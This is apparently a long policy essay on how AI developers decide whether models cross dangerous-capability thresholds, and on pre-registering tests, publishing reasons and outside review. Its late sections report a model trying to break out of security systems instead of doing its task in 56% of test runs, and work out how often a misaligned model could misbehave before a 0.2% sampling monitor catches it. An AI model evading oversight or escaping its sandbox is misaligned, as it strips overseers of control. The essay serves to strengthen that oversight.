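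Saturated tests are harder to plan for, because saturation isn't always visible in the score. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a case involving a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, and its o1 model and the newer o3 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version that asks for every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which came out after OpenAI's report. But a reader could easily have concluded from the two equal scores that the risk was not growing.

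A rule that declares a test saturated at, say, 90% would not have caught this. Comparing models would also help. If a new model is clearly better than its predecessor at most things but scores the same on this test, the developer should suspect the test. The plan can name a harder test to use in that case, and should also cover what happens if there isn't one. A saturated test cannot show that a model is below the threshold, so by default the developer should treat the model as over it until there is better evidence. That would give the developer a strong reason to have the harder test ready. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* suggests that independent bodies should keep some test questions secret, because models do better on public questions as those questions circulate.

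### Deposits and deviations

Fixing the plan in advance achieves little if the developer can quietly edit it later, so someone else should hold a dated copy. Publishing everything might help attackers or let the test questions leak into training data. For this reason, *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives full credit for a plan shared with a credible third party, such as the British and American government institutes that test AI models. The developer could also publish a hash of the plan, a short string of characters calculated from the file that would change if anyone altered a single word.

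A developer has to deposit its tests and cut-offs before it sees any results, including informal ones. Developers try out models throughout training, so a team may have a good idea of the score before the official test. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* would require researchers to disclose their pilot runs and how many prompts they tried. A researcher who tested fifteen prompts and registered one may have done nothing wrong, but readers should know about the other fourteen, because the registered prompt may be the one that gave the expected answer.

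Plans also go wrong, and a log of deviations lets the developer depart from one honestly. For example, in *Preregistration in practice*, a study of pre-registration, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) realised after registering their analysis that one of their comparisons was unfair. They changed it, explained why, and reported the result both ways, which showed that the change had made no difference. An AI developer that replaced a test halfway through could also explain why and publish both scores.

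### How close AI developers have come

Anthropic's first policy is probably the nearest thing to a real trial of this approach. It listed the tasks for testing whether a model could copy itself and survive without human help, and set the cut-off at an overall success rate of 50%. If a model reached the cut-off, Anthropic said it would pause training and investigate, unless the next level of security was ready. If the test proved more cautious than the sixfold margin required, the company would design new tests and amend the policy before training continued. These rules let Anthropic correct a mistaken test, but not ignore one because the result was inconvenient. However, Anthropic alone judged whether the test had been too cautious, and after about a year it stopped specifying tests in advance.

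Developers have since published a good deal about their tests, but less about which results would have changed their conclusions. Reed and colleagues examined OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. None of the three stated concretely what those results would be. OpenAI sets indicative thresholds internally, and Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but did not explain how they would combine. Three reports are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed.

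The proposals from 2025 and 2026 are sensible, but no developer seems to have registered a complete plan for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and then published the results alongside it. Any estimate of how much this would help has to rely on evidence from other fields.

### What happened in medicine and psychology

Cancer research suggests that a registry achieves little by itself. Pellat, Boutron and Ravaud (2022), in *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer*, compared 101 published trials with their entries in ClinicalTrials.gov, an American registry. Each entry names a primary outcome, the main result by which the trial is to be judged. Researchers had registered 49 of the trials only after starting them. In 23 trials, the primary outcome in the article differed from the one in the registry, and none of those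 articles mentioned the change.

The switches did not always help the researchers. Pellat and colleagues could judge the effect in 16 cases, and the change favoured a statistically significant result in six of them. Some of the others may have been due to carelessness. But a doctor who read only the article would not have known that a switch had been made.

Registering trials in advance may somewhat reduce outcome switching. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado (2017), in *Outcome switching in randomized controlled oncology trials reporting on surrogate endpoints*, found switched outcomes in 14% of the 138 cancer drug trials that researchers had registered in advance and 24% of the 78 that they had registered late. The gap is suggestive but could be chance (p = 0.06). Companies switched outcomes less often than researchers with non-profit funding, which gives some hope that AI companies could do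 this properly. The reason may be that companies hire professionals to plan their trials, or that they don't publish the bad ones.

The original plan and its date are worth keeping because researchers can update their registry entries, so even a match between the registry and the article can mislead. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that a substantial proportion of trials changed their registered primary outcome after the listed start and completion dates, and that trials with changes were more likely to report a significant result.

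The most striking evidence in favour comes from heart disease. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were in the registry before publication. Twelve of the later trials found significant benefits on some other measure, so the success rate might have looked much the same as before 2000 if researchers had been free to choose their main result afterwards.

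Registration probably explains some of the fall, but nobody can say how much. According to the start dates that Kaplan and Irvin list, 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, and the registry opened only in February of that year, so those trials can have been registered only after they had started. Around 2000, journals also began to want fuller reporting, and there may have been fewer good new heart drugs to find. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether later trials more often compared a new drug with an effective older one, which would make a benefit harder to show, and found that they did not.

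The evidence from psychology is more disappointing. Van den Akker and colleagues matched 193 pre-registered studies with 193 similar ones that were not pre-registered. In the registered studies 69% of results were positive, against 68% in the others, though the share should have been lower if pre-registration stopped researchers from massaging their data. The registered studies were larger, with a median of 216 participants rather than 116, and 55% of them had calculated the sample size they needed, compared with 23% of the others. But researchers chose whether to register, so even these differences may reflect the kind of researcher who registers rather than registration itself.

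Results look very different for registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to accept the article before the researchers collect any data. An earlier study by Scheel and colleagues, which van den Akker and colleagues summarise, found positive results in 44% of registered reports and 96% of ordinary psychology papers. That gap is very large, although the two groups may have tested different kinds of hypothesis, and part of it comes from journals publishing negative results that they would otherwise have rejected.

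### Why some schemes worked better

The amount of detail in a registration seems to make a difference. Ellis (2022), in *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, describes an experiment in which 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on the same brain scans. No two teams analysed the data the same way, and their results varied widely. A registration that named only the hypothesis would have left each team free to choose how to analyse the data. Siddique, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden*, cite research in which studies with a full analysis plan had fewer signs of manipulated statistics, but registration alone did not have the same association.

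Somebody also has to compare the plan with the report. Siddique and colleagues mention a review of 67 trials published in five leading medical journals in 2021, long after those journals had begun to require registration. Each article added an average of 5.3 outcomes without saying so, and the articles reported only 58% of the outcomes the researchers had specified. Apparently no editor had insisted that the articles follow the plans. With registered reports, the journal already knows the plan because it approved it.

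Registered reports also change a psychologist's incentives, because a study that finds nothing still gets published. Registering a test would do less to change an AI developer's incentives, because finding a dangerous ability leads to delay and expense however early the test was registered. Even if an outside reviewer approved the plan in advance and the developer promised to publish either result, the developer would still hope for a low score.

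Researchers usually want to find an effect, whereas a developer would generally prefer to find no dangerous ability, and a poor test can easily produce that result. Twenty tasks that a model could easily fail, with one attempt at each, could be perfectly pre-registered and still be useless as an evaluation. In psychology, larger studies were a modest side benefit of pre-registration, but for a developer trying to rule out a dangerous ability, a test large enough to detect it is most of what matters. Whoever receives the plan should therefore have the expertise to recognise when a test is too weak, and should say so before it begins.

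### Can a developer know its tests in advance?

The main objection to pre-registration comes from Anthropic, which argues that AI is changing too fast for it to say in advance which tests will be decisive. The company has more experience running these tests than most of its critics. But it accepts that flexibility has a drawback, since one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

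The best tests keep changing, but this is mostly a problem for company policies, which have to last for months or years. A pre-registered plan covers one model and perhaps a few weeks. The team has to know which tests it will run by the day before testing starts, so it can write them down. The changes are a good argument against asking the board to approve each test, but a weak one against sending a dated file to a government institute.

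A plan can also allow for surprises by being conditional. For example, the team might commit to running a trial with human novices if the model solves more than 40 of 100 tasks, and to counting the model as below the threshold if the novices do no better than a comparison group. If a better test appears in the meantime, the team can register a new version of the plan with a new date. Changes made before anyone has seen a result need only a short explanation, while later ones should come with the results under both versions. Reed and colleagues suggest a looser approach, in which the developer publishes a list of the evidence that would indicate a substantially higher risk than expected, and can reinterpret it as it learns more. That would be a good start, but it will not do much to stop a self-serving reading after the test unless the developer also has to record when and why it reinterpreted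 the list.

A plan can cover even evidence that depends on judgment. A developer that surveys its own staff, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.6, can record the questions, who will answer them and how many of those people would have to express concern to change its conclusion. For the automated-research threshold, Anthropic could register the baseline pace of progress and the data it will use to measure any acceleration.

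An engineer may still notice a model doing something that no test covered, and this should count even though it was not in the plan. The fairest rule is probably that unplanned evidence can put a model over the threshold at any time, but can bring one back under only if an outside reviewer agrees. This would sometimes delay a harmless model while the reviewer works through the new evidence, but that seems reasonable to ask of a developer that has chosen its own tests, margin and rules.

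## Publishing the reasons for a determination

A registered plan shows how a developer meant to treat its evidence, but somebody still has to decide from the results whether the model has crossed the threshold. If the developer publishes only its decision, outsiders cannot tell whether it had strong evidence or read the threshold narrowly. It also needs to publish its reasons, in enough detail that outsiders can disagree with them.

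### What the statement should contain

Suppose a developer tests a model against a threshold for AI that can "significantly help" science graduates make a known weapon, and decides the model has not crossed it. A useful statement of reasons might look like this.

| Part of the statement | Example |
|---|---|
| Text of the threshold | The model can "significantly help" people with a science degree |
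| Reading adopted | At least twice as many people produce a workable plan with the model as with a search engine |
| Reading rejected | A comparison with last year's model, because the total danger could then grow unnoticed |
| Evidence for a crossing | 18 of 60 people succeeded with the model and 10 of 60 with a search engine, a ratio of 1.8 |
| Evidence against | The ratio is below two, and experts found the model's advice on equipment unreliable |
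| What would have changed the finding | Two more successes with the model |
| Internal dissent | Three of eleven reviewers thought the trial was too small to rule out a doubling |
| Redactions | The trial's tasks, which could help an attacker |

Readers can use these figures to confirm that the three dissenters have a reasonable objection. In a trial this small, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9 to about 3.6, so the developer has not ruled out a doubling. Readers could not have worked this out if the developer had said only that the model was "below the threshold".

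A developer can easily leave out the reading it rejected, but publishing that reading makes a later change of mind much harder to hide. If the developer rejects a comparison with last year's model and later adopts that comparison, it will have to contradict its own earlier argument. Anthropic openly rejected a reading in the changelog to version 3.4 of its policy, where it explained why steady progress that depends on AI would not count as crossing the threshold.

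Anthropic's policy requires the company to ask its staff for criticism of each draft Risk Report. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust all receive this criticism, but the policy does not require the company to publish any of it. Anthropic's August 2026 report does include objections from Claude, in the model's own review of the section on misalignment (the danger that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend). A published count of how many human reviewers disagreed, with their main reasons, would be more useful and need not name anyone.

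### What Anthropic has promised to publish

Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. The report also covers models used only internally if they could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of any newly released model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of those two kinds, it must publish an analysis of that model within 30 days.

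For each danger, Anthropic has to discuss whether its models have crossed the relevant threshold and, separately, how much risk remains after its safeguards. Good safeguards may keep the risk low even when a model is well past the threshold.

The policy also distinguishes absolute risk, the danger from Anthropic's own models, from marginal risk, the danger those models add given that other companies' models exist. If a rival already sells a model that would help a terrorist just as much, Anthropic's marginal risk may be close to zero while its absolute risk is high. One company can reasonably point to its low marginal risk, but every company can do the same, which would leave none of them responsible for the total risk.

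Anthropic promises to always report absolute risk and to admit when it is significant. It must provide a full analysis of marginal risk only if it thinks the risk across the industry is high and uses a comparison with other developers to help justify going ahead. It must then describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how much the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report by themselves, but if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must approve it too. This extra check is sensible, although the company itself judges whether the role was major.

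The rules on redaction are looser. Anthropic says it aims to minimise redactions and lists legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and privacy as possible reasons for them, without ruling out others. It must disclose every redaction in the public version and aims to justify each one briefly, though it warns that the justification will often be very general.

GovAI wrote in March 2026 that no other frontier AI company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

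### "Less confident" in August

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. It rated the risk from automated research as low and found that its models had not met the threshold. However, SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, quotes the company as being "less confident in this assessment" than before. According to a news item on the trading platform Webull, Anthropic was less confident because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate.

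The report gives evidence on both ways of meeting the threshold. To assess the first, whether models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, the company used CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of technical problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. The test excludes problems that Claude Mythos Preview could reliably diagnose. The policy sets no pass mark, but Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic thought a model scoring 85% could fully substitute for its research staff. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, and the unreleased internal model's score of 62.8% closed about a quarter of the gap to 85%.

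This comes close to stating what would have changed the finding, and it is much more useful than a general assurance that models cannot yet replace senior researchers. Readers would still want to know why Anthropic chose 85%. A model that scored 82%, for example, would miss that mark but pass one set at 80%.

The second way to cross the threshold is a doubling in the pace of progress. Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its main codebases. It thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast. On an index of overall capability, the Mythos models were several months ahead of the earlier trend. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believed that AI assistance had not caused this jump. He finds it hard to reconcile the graph with the progress he sees. The cause matters because the jump would be evidence of a crossing if AI had produced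 it.

Anthropic also explained how it understood the threshold. It worries most about a runaway process that multiplies effective scale by between a thousand and ten billion within a year. A doubling of the pace, which would mean 81-fold growth in the policy's example, is only a possible early warning of this. This helps explain why Anthropic could report a pace fairly close to double and still rate the risk as low. But it also weakens the case for waiting for clear evidence, since an early warning is of little use if it comes late.

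"Less confident" could mean a fall from 95% to 90% or from 80% to 55%. Anthropic's most concrete tests were saturating, so it must have based the finding largely on CoBench and on estimates of the pace. The company could have given its remaining confidence as a rough percentage without revealing anything about how it trains its models.

### OpenAI's finding on Astra

OpenAI reached the opposite kind of finding a few weeks later. Under its safety framework, a model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems "without human intervention". The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

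On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level. It had come to that conclusion the night before. OpenAI gave hardly any evidence, but as a precaution it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent.

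OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, gives fuller reasons for designating the model Critical, the first to receive that label from the company. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the test material in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days in the process. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser's sandbox to run commands on the underlying computer, and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

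These are stronger reasons than Anthropic gave, mainly because OpenAI had an easier claim to prove. One working attack is enough to show that a model can build such an attack, but even a hundred failures may only show that the testers prompted it badly. A developer that finds a model below a threshold therefore needs to explain its finding more fully, though it usually has a commercial reason not to. OpenAI's finding delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. It was also an advertisement of sorts, because a model that can break into a well-protected browser is attractive to companies that want to secure their own.

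Both companies had a test that was no longer informative. OpenAI replaced its test with a newer one and brought in experts, while Anthropic kept its finding but with less confidence. Anthropic's problem was harder, since writing new tests of research ability takes longer than collecting 20 recent software flaws. But its response gave readers less evidence for judging its finding.

OpenAI's statement also has gaps. It quotes both conditions but does not specify which one Astra met. The first requires success against "many" critical systems, and the statement gives only a browser and an operating system as examples. OpenAI may have had other evidence or read "many" loosely. Its summary also changes "without human intervention" to "without a person guiding each step", which would allow a person to guide some steps. These looser readings are cautious because they make it easier to declare that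 a threshold has been crossed, but OpenAI does not explain them.

OpenAI gave weaker reasons for releasing Astra than for calling it Critical. It judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Part of its evidence was that Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task in 56% of runs, while Astra never attempted a break-in. The improvement is large, and OpenAI has further filters for requests that the model does not refuse. But OpenAI did not say what refusal rate would have been too low for release, and it left many details for a later document.

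### Comparing one statement with the next

Statements of reasons become more useful as they accumulate. If OpenAI decides next year that a model that attacks one browser and one operating system is not Critical, because two systems are not "many", anyone can point to Astra as a precedent. The company would then have to defend the change in public.

Anthropic's two Risk Reports already let readers see some changes. In August the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", mainly because of recent cybersecurity incidents, though it said its arguments probably still supported "very low". The change was cautious, but it means the same arguments can now lead to two different ratings. Mowshowitz notes that the ratings have no strict definitions, so readers who next see "very low" will have to work out which scale Anthropic used.

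Anthropic also corrected an old rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors used Anthropic's models for eleven months without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. A commentary on the report's security content, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that the setting responsible also stopped the system from recording what the filters would have caught. Anthropic searched the conversations it still had and found no sign of worrying misuse, but it still changed its February rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low". It made this change because the facts had changed, not because it read the threshold differently, and a good record should distinguish between these reasons.

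Anthropic's August finding was that research was not yet twice as fast, while the November determination that Zinner quotes was based on forecasts. The policy allows both, but readers comparing the two documents will want to know whether the company also considered its forecasts in August, and what it would have found if it had relied on them.

Readers can compare versions of a report only if the old ones remain available. After Anthropic prepared to revise the February report that METR had reviewed, METR (2026) kept both its original and updated reviews online, with an appendix on the differences between them. Developers should do the same with their own reports.

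### Reasons written afterwards, and reasons left out

A company may decide first and find its reasons later. Experiments on self-serving judgment suggest that people are good at this, and a long document gives them plenty of room to do it. Anthropic's schedule makes it more likely, because the company does not publish a Risk Report with each release. It may use a model internally and explain the decision in the next report, where, under its policy, it should consider whether the decision still looks reasonable. A company will seldom conclude that its own decision no longer looks reasonable. Registering its reading of the threshold and the cut-off before testing would help, because the published reasons would have to match them.

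Redactions can also remove important information. The August report lists ten security controls that protect Anthropic's models from theft, but the company redacted caveats on six of them without saying which six. It also withheld specific weaknesses in its internal monitoring, to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data. Both decisions are easy to defend, because the details would help a thief or a misbehaving model. Leaving out Anthropic's central estimate of its research speed-up is much harder to defend. When Anthropic later redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, it said it was removing confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers". That may be a good reason to hide methods, but a competitor would learn very little about building a model from the speed-up estimate, which was slightly below two.

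Under the policy, a report is "significantly redacted" if someone who reads only the public version cannot meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. Either of the two executives who approve the report can decide that it is, as can the board or the Trust. But Anthropic needs an outside review only when a model is past the automated-research threshold, so it has no duty to get a review when it finds that no model has crossed it. This seems backwards, since a company is more likely to be wrong in its own favour when it reports that a threshold has not been met. The Trust can ask for a review in any case, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report and thinks it should next time.

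GovAI's more fundamental objection is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses its own redactions. GovAI compares this to marking one's own homework. That is true, but publishing the reasons for a determination makes it much easier for outsiders to check.

The August report's estimate for new biological weapons is a good example. As Mowshowitz reports it, Anthropic put the chance that a given well-resourced group would try to make such a weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1–10%, and the chance that somebody would then use the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5–20% per decade. At the high end, these multiply to 1 in 500 for each group. The total he quotes is 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit about ten such groups. Mowshowitz thinks major states would try far more often if they expected to succeed, and that the figure for use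 is much too low, especially for accidents. He may be wrong, but he can say exactly which numbers he disputes and Anthropic can answer him, which would not be possible if the report had given only a rating of "low".

Other readers can do similar calculations. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably have to misbehave several times to cause a catastrophe, and that monitoring would catch at least one attempt. However, the monitor samples only 0.2% of some internal traffic, so a model would have to misbehave about 350 times there before the monitor had an even chance of sampling at least one attempt. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, which covers the report's security content, the incidents that led the company to raise its misalignment rating all happened in this kind of traffic.

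Outsiders can even redo the whole determination. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared the wording of Anthropic's threshold with the evidence METR had published and concluded on 6 November that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. Anthropic declared the threshold met four days later, although it based this on its forecasts. Without METR's evidence, Cotra would probably have struggled to make the same case from the public Risk Report alone.

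But outsiders can find faults only in what a company chooses to write down. Mowshowitz thought somewhat better of Anthropic after the August report because it disclosed several embarrassing mistakes that the company could have kept quiet, but he says this assumes that the company is not silently leaving out the worst. A redaction leaves a visible gap. If a developer runs a test, dislikes the result and never mentions it, the published reasons can look complete, and only its own staff or an outsider with access to its records could notice.

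## Review by outside experts

External review gives outside experts access to a developer's unpublished evidence so that they can assess its decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold. They might notice a test that the developer ran but never mentioned, or a term that it interpreted more narrowly than it did last year. How likely they are to notice such things depends on how the review works, which developers have so far mostly decided themselves.

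The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes assessors who review a developer's own assessment from those who apply independent methods. Reviewing the developer's assessment is usually quicker and cheaper. But a reviewer can confirm every figure in a trial without asking whether the developer compared the model with the right baseline. To catch a self-serving reading, the reviewer has to check how the developer interpreted the threshold as well as the arithmetic.

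### What triggers a review

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must complete an external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the automated-research threshold, and the public version is "significantly redacted". Anthropic alone judges whether a model is highly capable. The public version counts as significantly redacted if either of the two executives, the board or the Trust finds that it is, so an executive who disagrees cannot overrule the Trust. A useful side effect is that Anthropic can avoid a compulsory review by publishing more of the report.

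The condition about the model is the weak one because it exempts a company that wrongly finds its models below the threshold. Even serious doubts about biological weapons never trigger a review. The duty also covers only Risk Reports, not the separate analyses Anthropic publishes when it releases a much more capable model between reports.

Even Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met the threshold may not be enough to require outside review, because it was based on forecasts and not on the newest model. The duty depends on whether a model in the report crosses the threshold, so Anthropic could argue that it has met the threshold as a company but that its next report covers no highly capable model. This reading would be strained, but the text allows it.

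The Trust can fill some of these gaps, because Anthropic must arrange a review of all or part of a Risk Report whenever the Trust asks for one. But that review may be private, and then the public would not learn what the reviewer thought. Anthropic also wants to make public reviews a regular practice, and it has already arranged reviews that it was not required to. It showed METR the unredacted August report even though it had found no model past the threshold, and METR had earlier reviewed its determination on Claude Opus 4.6. These voluntary reviews are valuable, but a company can stop arranging them when it expects an unfavorable one.

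### Who picks and pays the reviewer

Anthropic chooses its reviewers after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve them. The Trust can reject a reviewer who seems too friendly, but the policy has no provision for the Trust to appoint one. In American surveillance cases, by contrast, the court can appoint its own outside advisers.

The conflict rules are fairly strict about investments and personal ties. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and neither may the people who carry out the review or their superiors. Those people also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. The rules are looser about business ties. Anthropic wants reviewers who have reasons to be candid and says, for example, that they should not be teams whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on it and similar companies. A firm that earned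 80% of its income from AI developers could argue that it met this standard. The policy also does not specify who pays for the review.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

AI companies have had too few outside reviews for anyone to measure how much it matters who picks and pays the reviewer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, measured this for industrial pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

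Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, for which auditors visit in three seasons and measure air and water pollution. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

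In a two-year experiment on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Duflo and colleagues randomly put 233 plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
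| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings |

Under the old rules, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. Engineers measured the same plants again and found that 29% of the audit readings had falsely put a plant within the limit. The new rules reduced these false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the old rules with its readings under the new ones. The reform therefore did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors.

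The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants polluted less. An honest audit put these plants at the most risk, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Repeat checks achieve little if auditors can still win business by being known as lenient, and a higher fee achieves little if a plant can bribe an auditor whose work nobody checks.

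### How far this applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other sectors. Still, random assignment and central payment would be fairly easy to copy. AI developers could pay into a common fund, and a body they do not control could assign reviewers at random and pay them a fixed fee from it. That body would have few reviewers to choose from, because only a handful of organisations can judge whether an AI model is dangerous, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms.

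The repeat checks are much harder to copy. In Gujarat, a second engineer could measure the same chimney with the same kind of equipment, typically about ten days after the auditor, and get a comparable reading. A second expert can also rerun a test on an AI model, confirm the score and find out whether more computing time would raise it. But no instrument measures whether a model can "significantly help" someone make a weapon, and two honest experts may disagree. If reviewers earned more for agreeing, they would have a reason to give the usual opinion instead of their own.

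Predictions offer a partial substitute, because they can eventually be checked against what happens. A reviewer might put a 70% chance on the next model scoring above 85% on CoBench, Anthropic's test of research ability, while a colleague says 40%. If it does, the first reviewer's squared error is 0.09 and the second's is 0.36. After enough predictions, these errors would show which reviewers tend to be too relaxed or too alarmed. But with only a few models a year, this could take a long time.

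The researchers had readings from hundreds of plants, enough to see them cluster just below the limit. There are too few AI safety findings to reveal such a pattern. METR calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a speed-up of 1.97 when the threshold was 2, but one result just under a threshold does not show that anyone skewed it. With so few findings, though, reviewers can check every one, and they should. Anthropic's policy lists four thresholds and the company publishes two to four Risk Reports a year, which makes about a dozen findings. If reviewers checked a random 20% of them, a company that skewed three findings would have a 51% chance of escaping review on all three.

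The reviewer's fee may also matter less than it did in Gujarat. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is assessing some of OpenAI's tests without payment from the company, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. But it can study OpenAI's unreleased models only as long as OpenAI allows it. Even an unpaid reviewer has a reason to soften its criticism, because it would lose most of its influence if it lost access. A developer could weaken that reason by guaranteeing access for several years, whatever the reviewer publishes.

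Outside audits will soon become more common, but perhaps in the form that worked badly in Gujarat. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the auditors will have much the same incentives as auditors had under Gujarat's old rules. They may also start work before they have a common standard, because the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. However, six companies would be enough to set up a common fund, and the accord would be a natural way to arrange it.

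### What the reviewer can see

Outsiders sometimes review a determination using only what the developer has published. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1, a predecessor of Mythos 5.2, could not replace the scarce specialists needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. A group of outside researchers reviewed the public evidence and agreed that the model was probably below the threshold, but were uneasy about how Anthropic had reached its conclusion.

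They could see that the finding depended mainly on the opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. Only three gave feedback on how much the model would help with chemical weapons. If the model would have alarmed 30% of suitable experts, a randomly chosen panel of three would include none of them 34% of the time, compared with 3% for a panel of ten.

The researchers could also check how hard Anthropic had tried on one automated test, which involved modelling and designing RNA sequences. Human participants had up to two or three hours. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the fragments of text that it reads and writes), which would cost about $50. The researchers assumed that suitable scientists earn $150 to $250 an hour, so the human time could be worth $300 to $750. They estimated that the people had two to ten times the resources of the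 model. Models often do better on difficult tasks with a larger budget, and this test seemed to leave room for improvement, so the model may have been capable of a higher score.

But the researchers could not find out whether it was, because they could not rerun the test or see Anthropic's results at several budgets. They also could not read the experts' conversations with the model or tell how close the three chemical experts had come to a different answer. Anthropic had given third parties a version similar to the final model to review for other dangers, such as acting autonomously, but it disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks. The researchers recommended giving a reviewer all the non-public data behind the finding and answers to follow-up questions, an arrangement SecureBio described in a report on one of Anthropic's recent Risk Reports.

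A compulsory review under version 3.4 would help somewhat. Anthropic would remove from the report only what it must for legal reasons, and it expects to spend some time answering reviewers' questions. However, Anthropic promises reviewers only the report, not the data behind it, so they might read a summary of what the experts thought without seeing any transcripts. Anthropic may also divide the report among several reviewers by expertise, in which case perhaps nobody outside the company would see the whole argument.

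In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

None of the four organisations is assigned to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes their assignments at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo is studying whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz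 thinks looks a lot like contract work. Transluce is spending six weeks on OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. These subjects are important, but if OpenAI read its "Critical" threshold narrowly next year, none of these assignments would require anyone to object.

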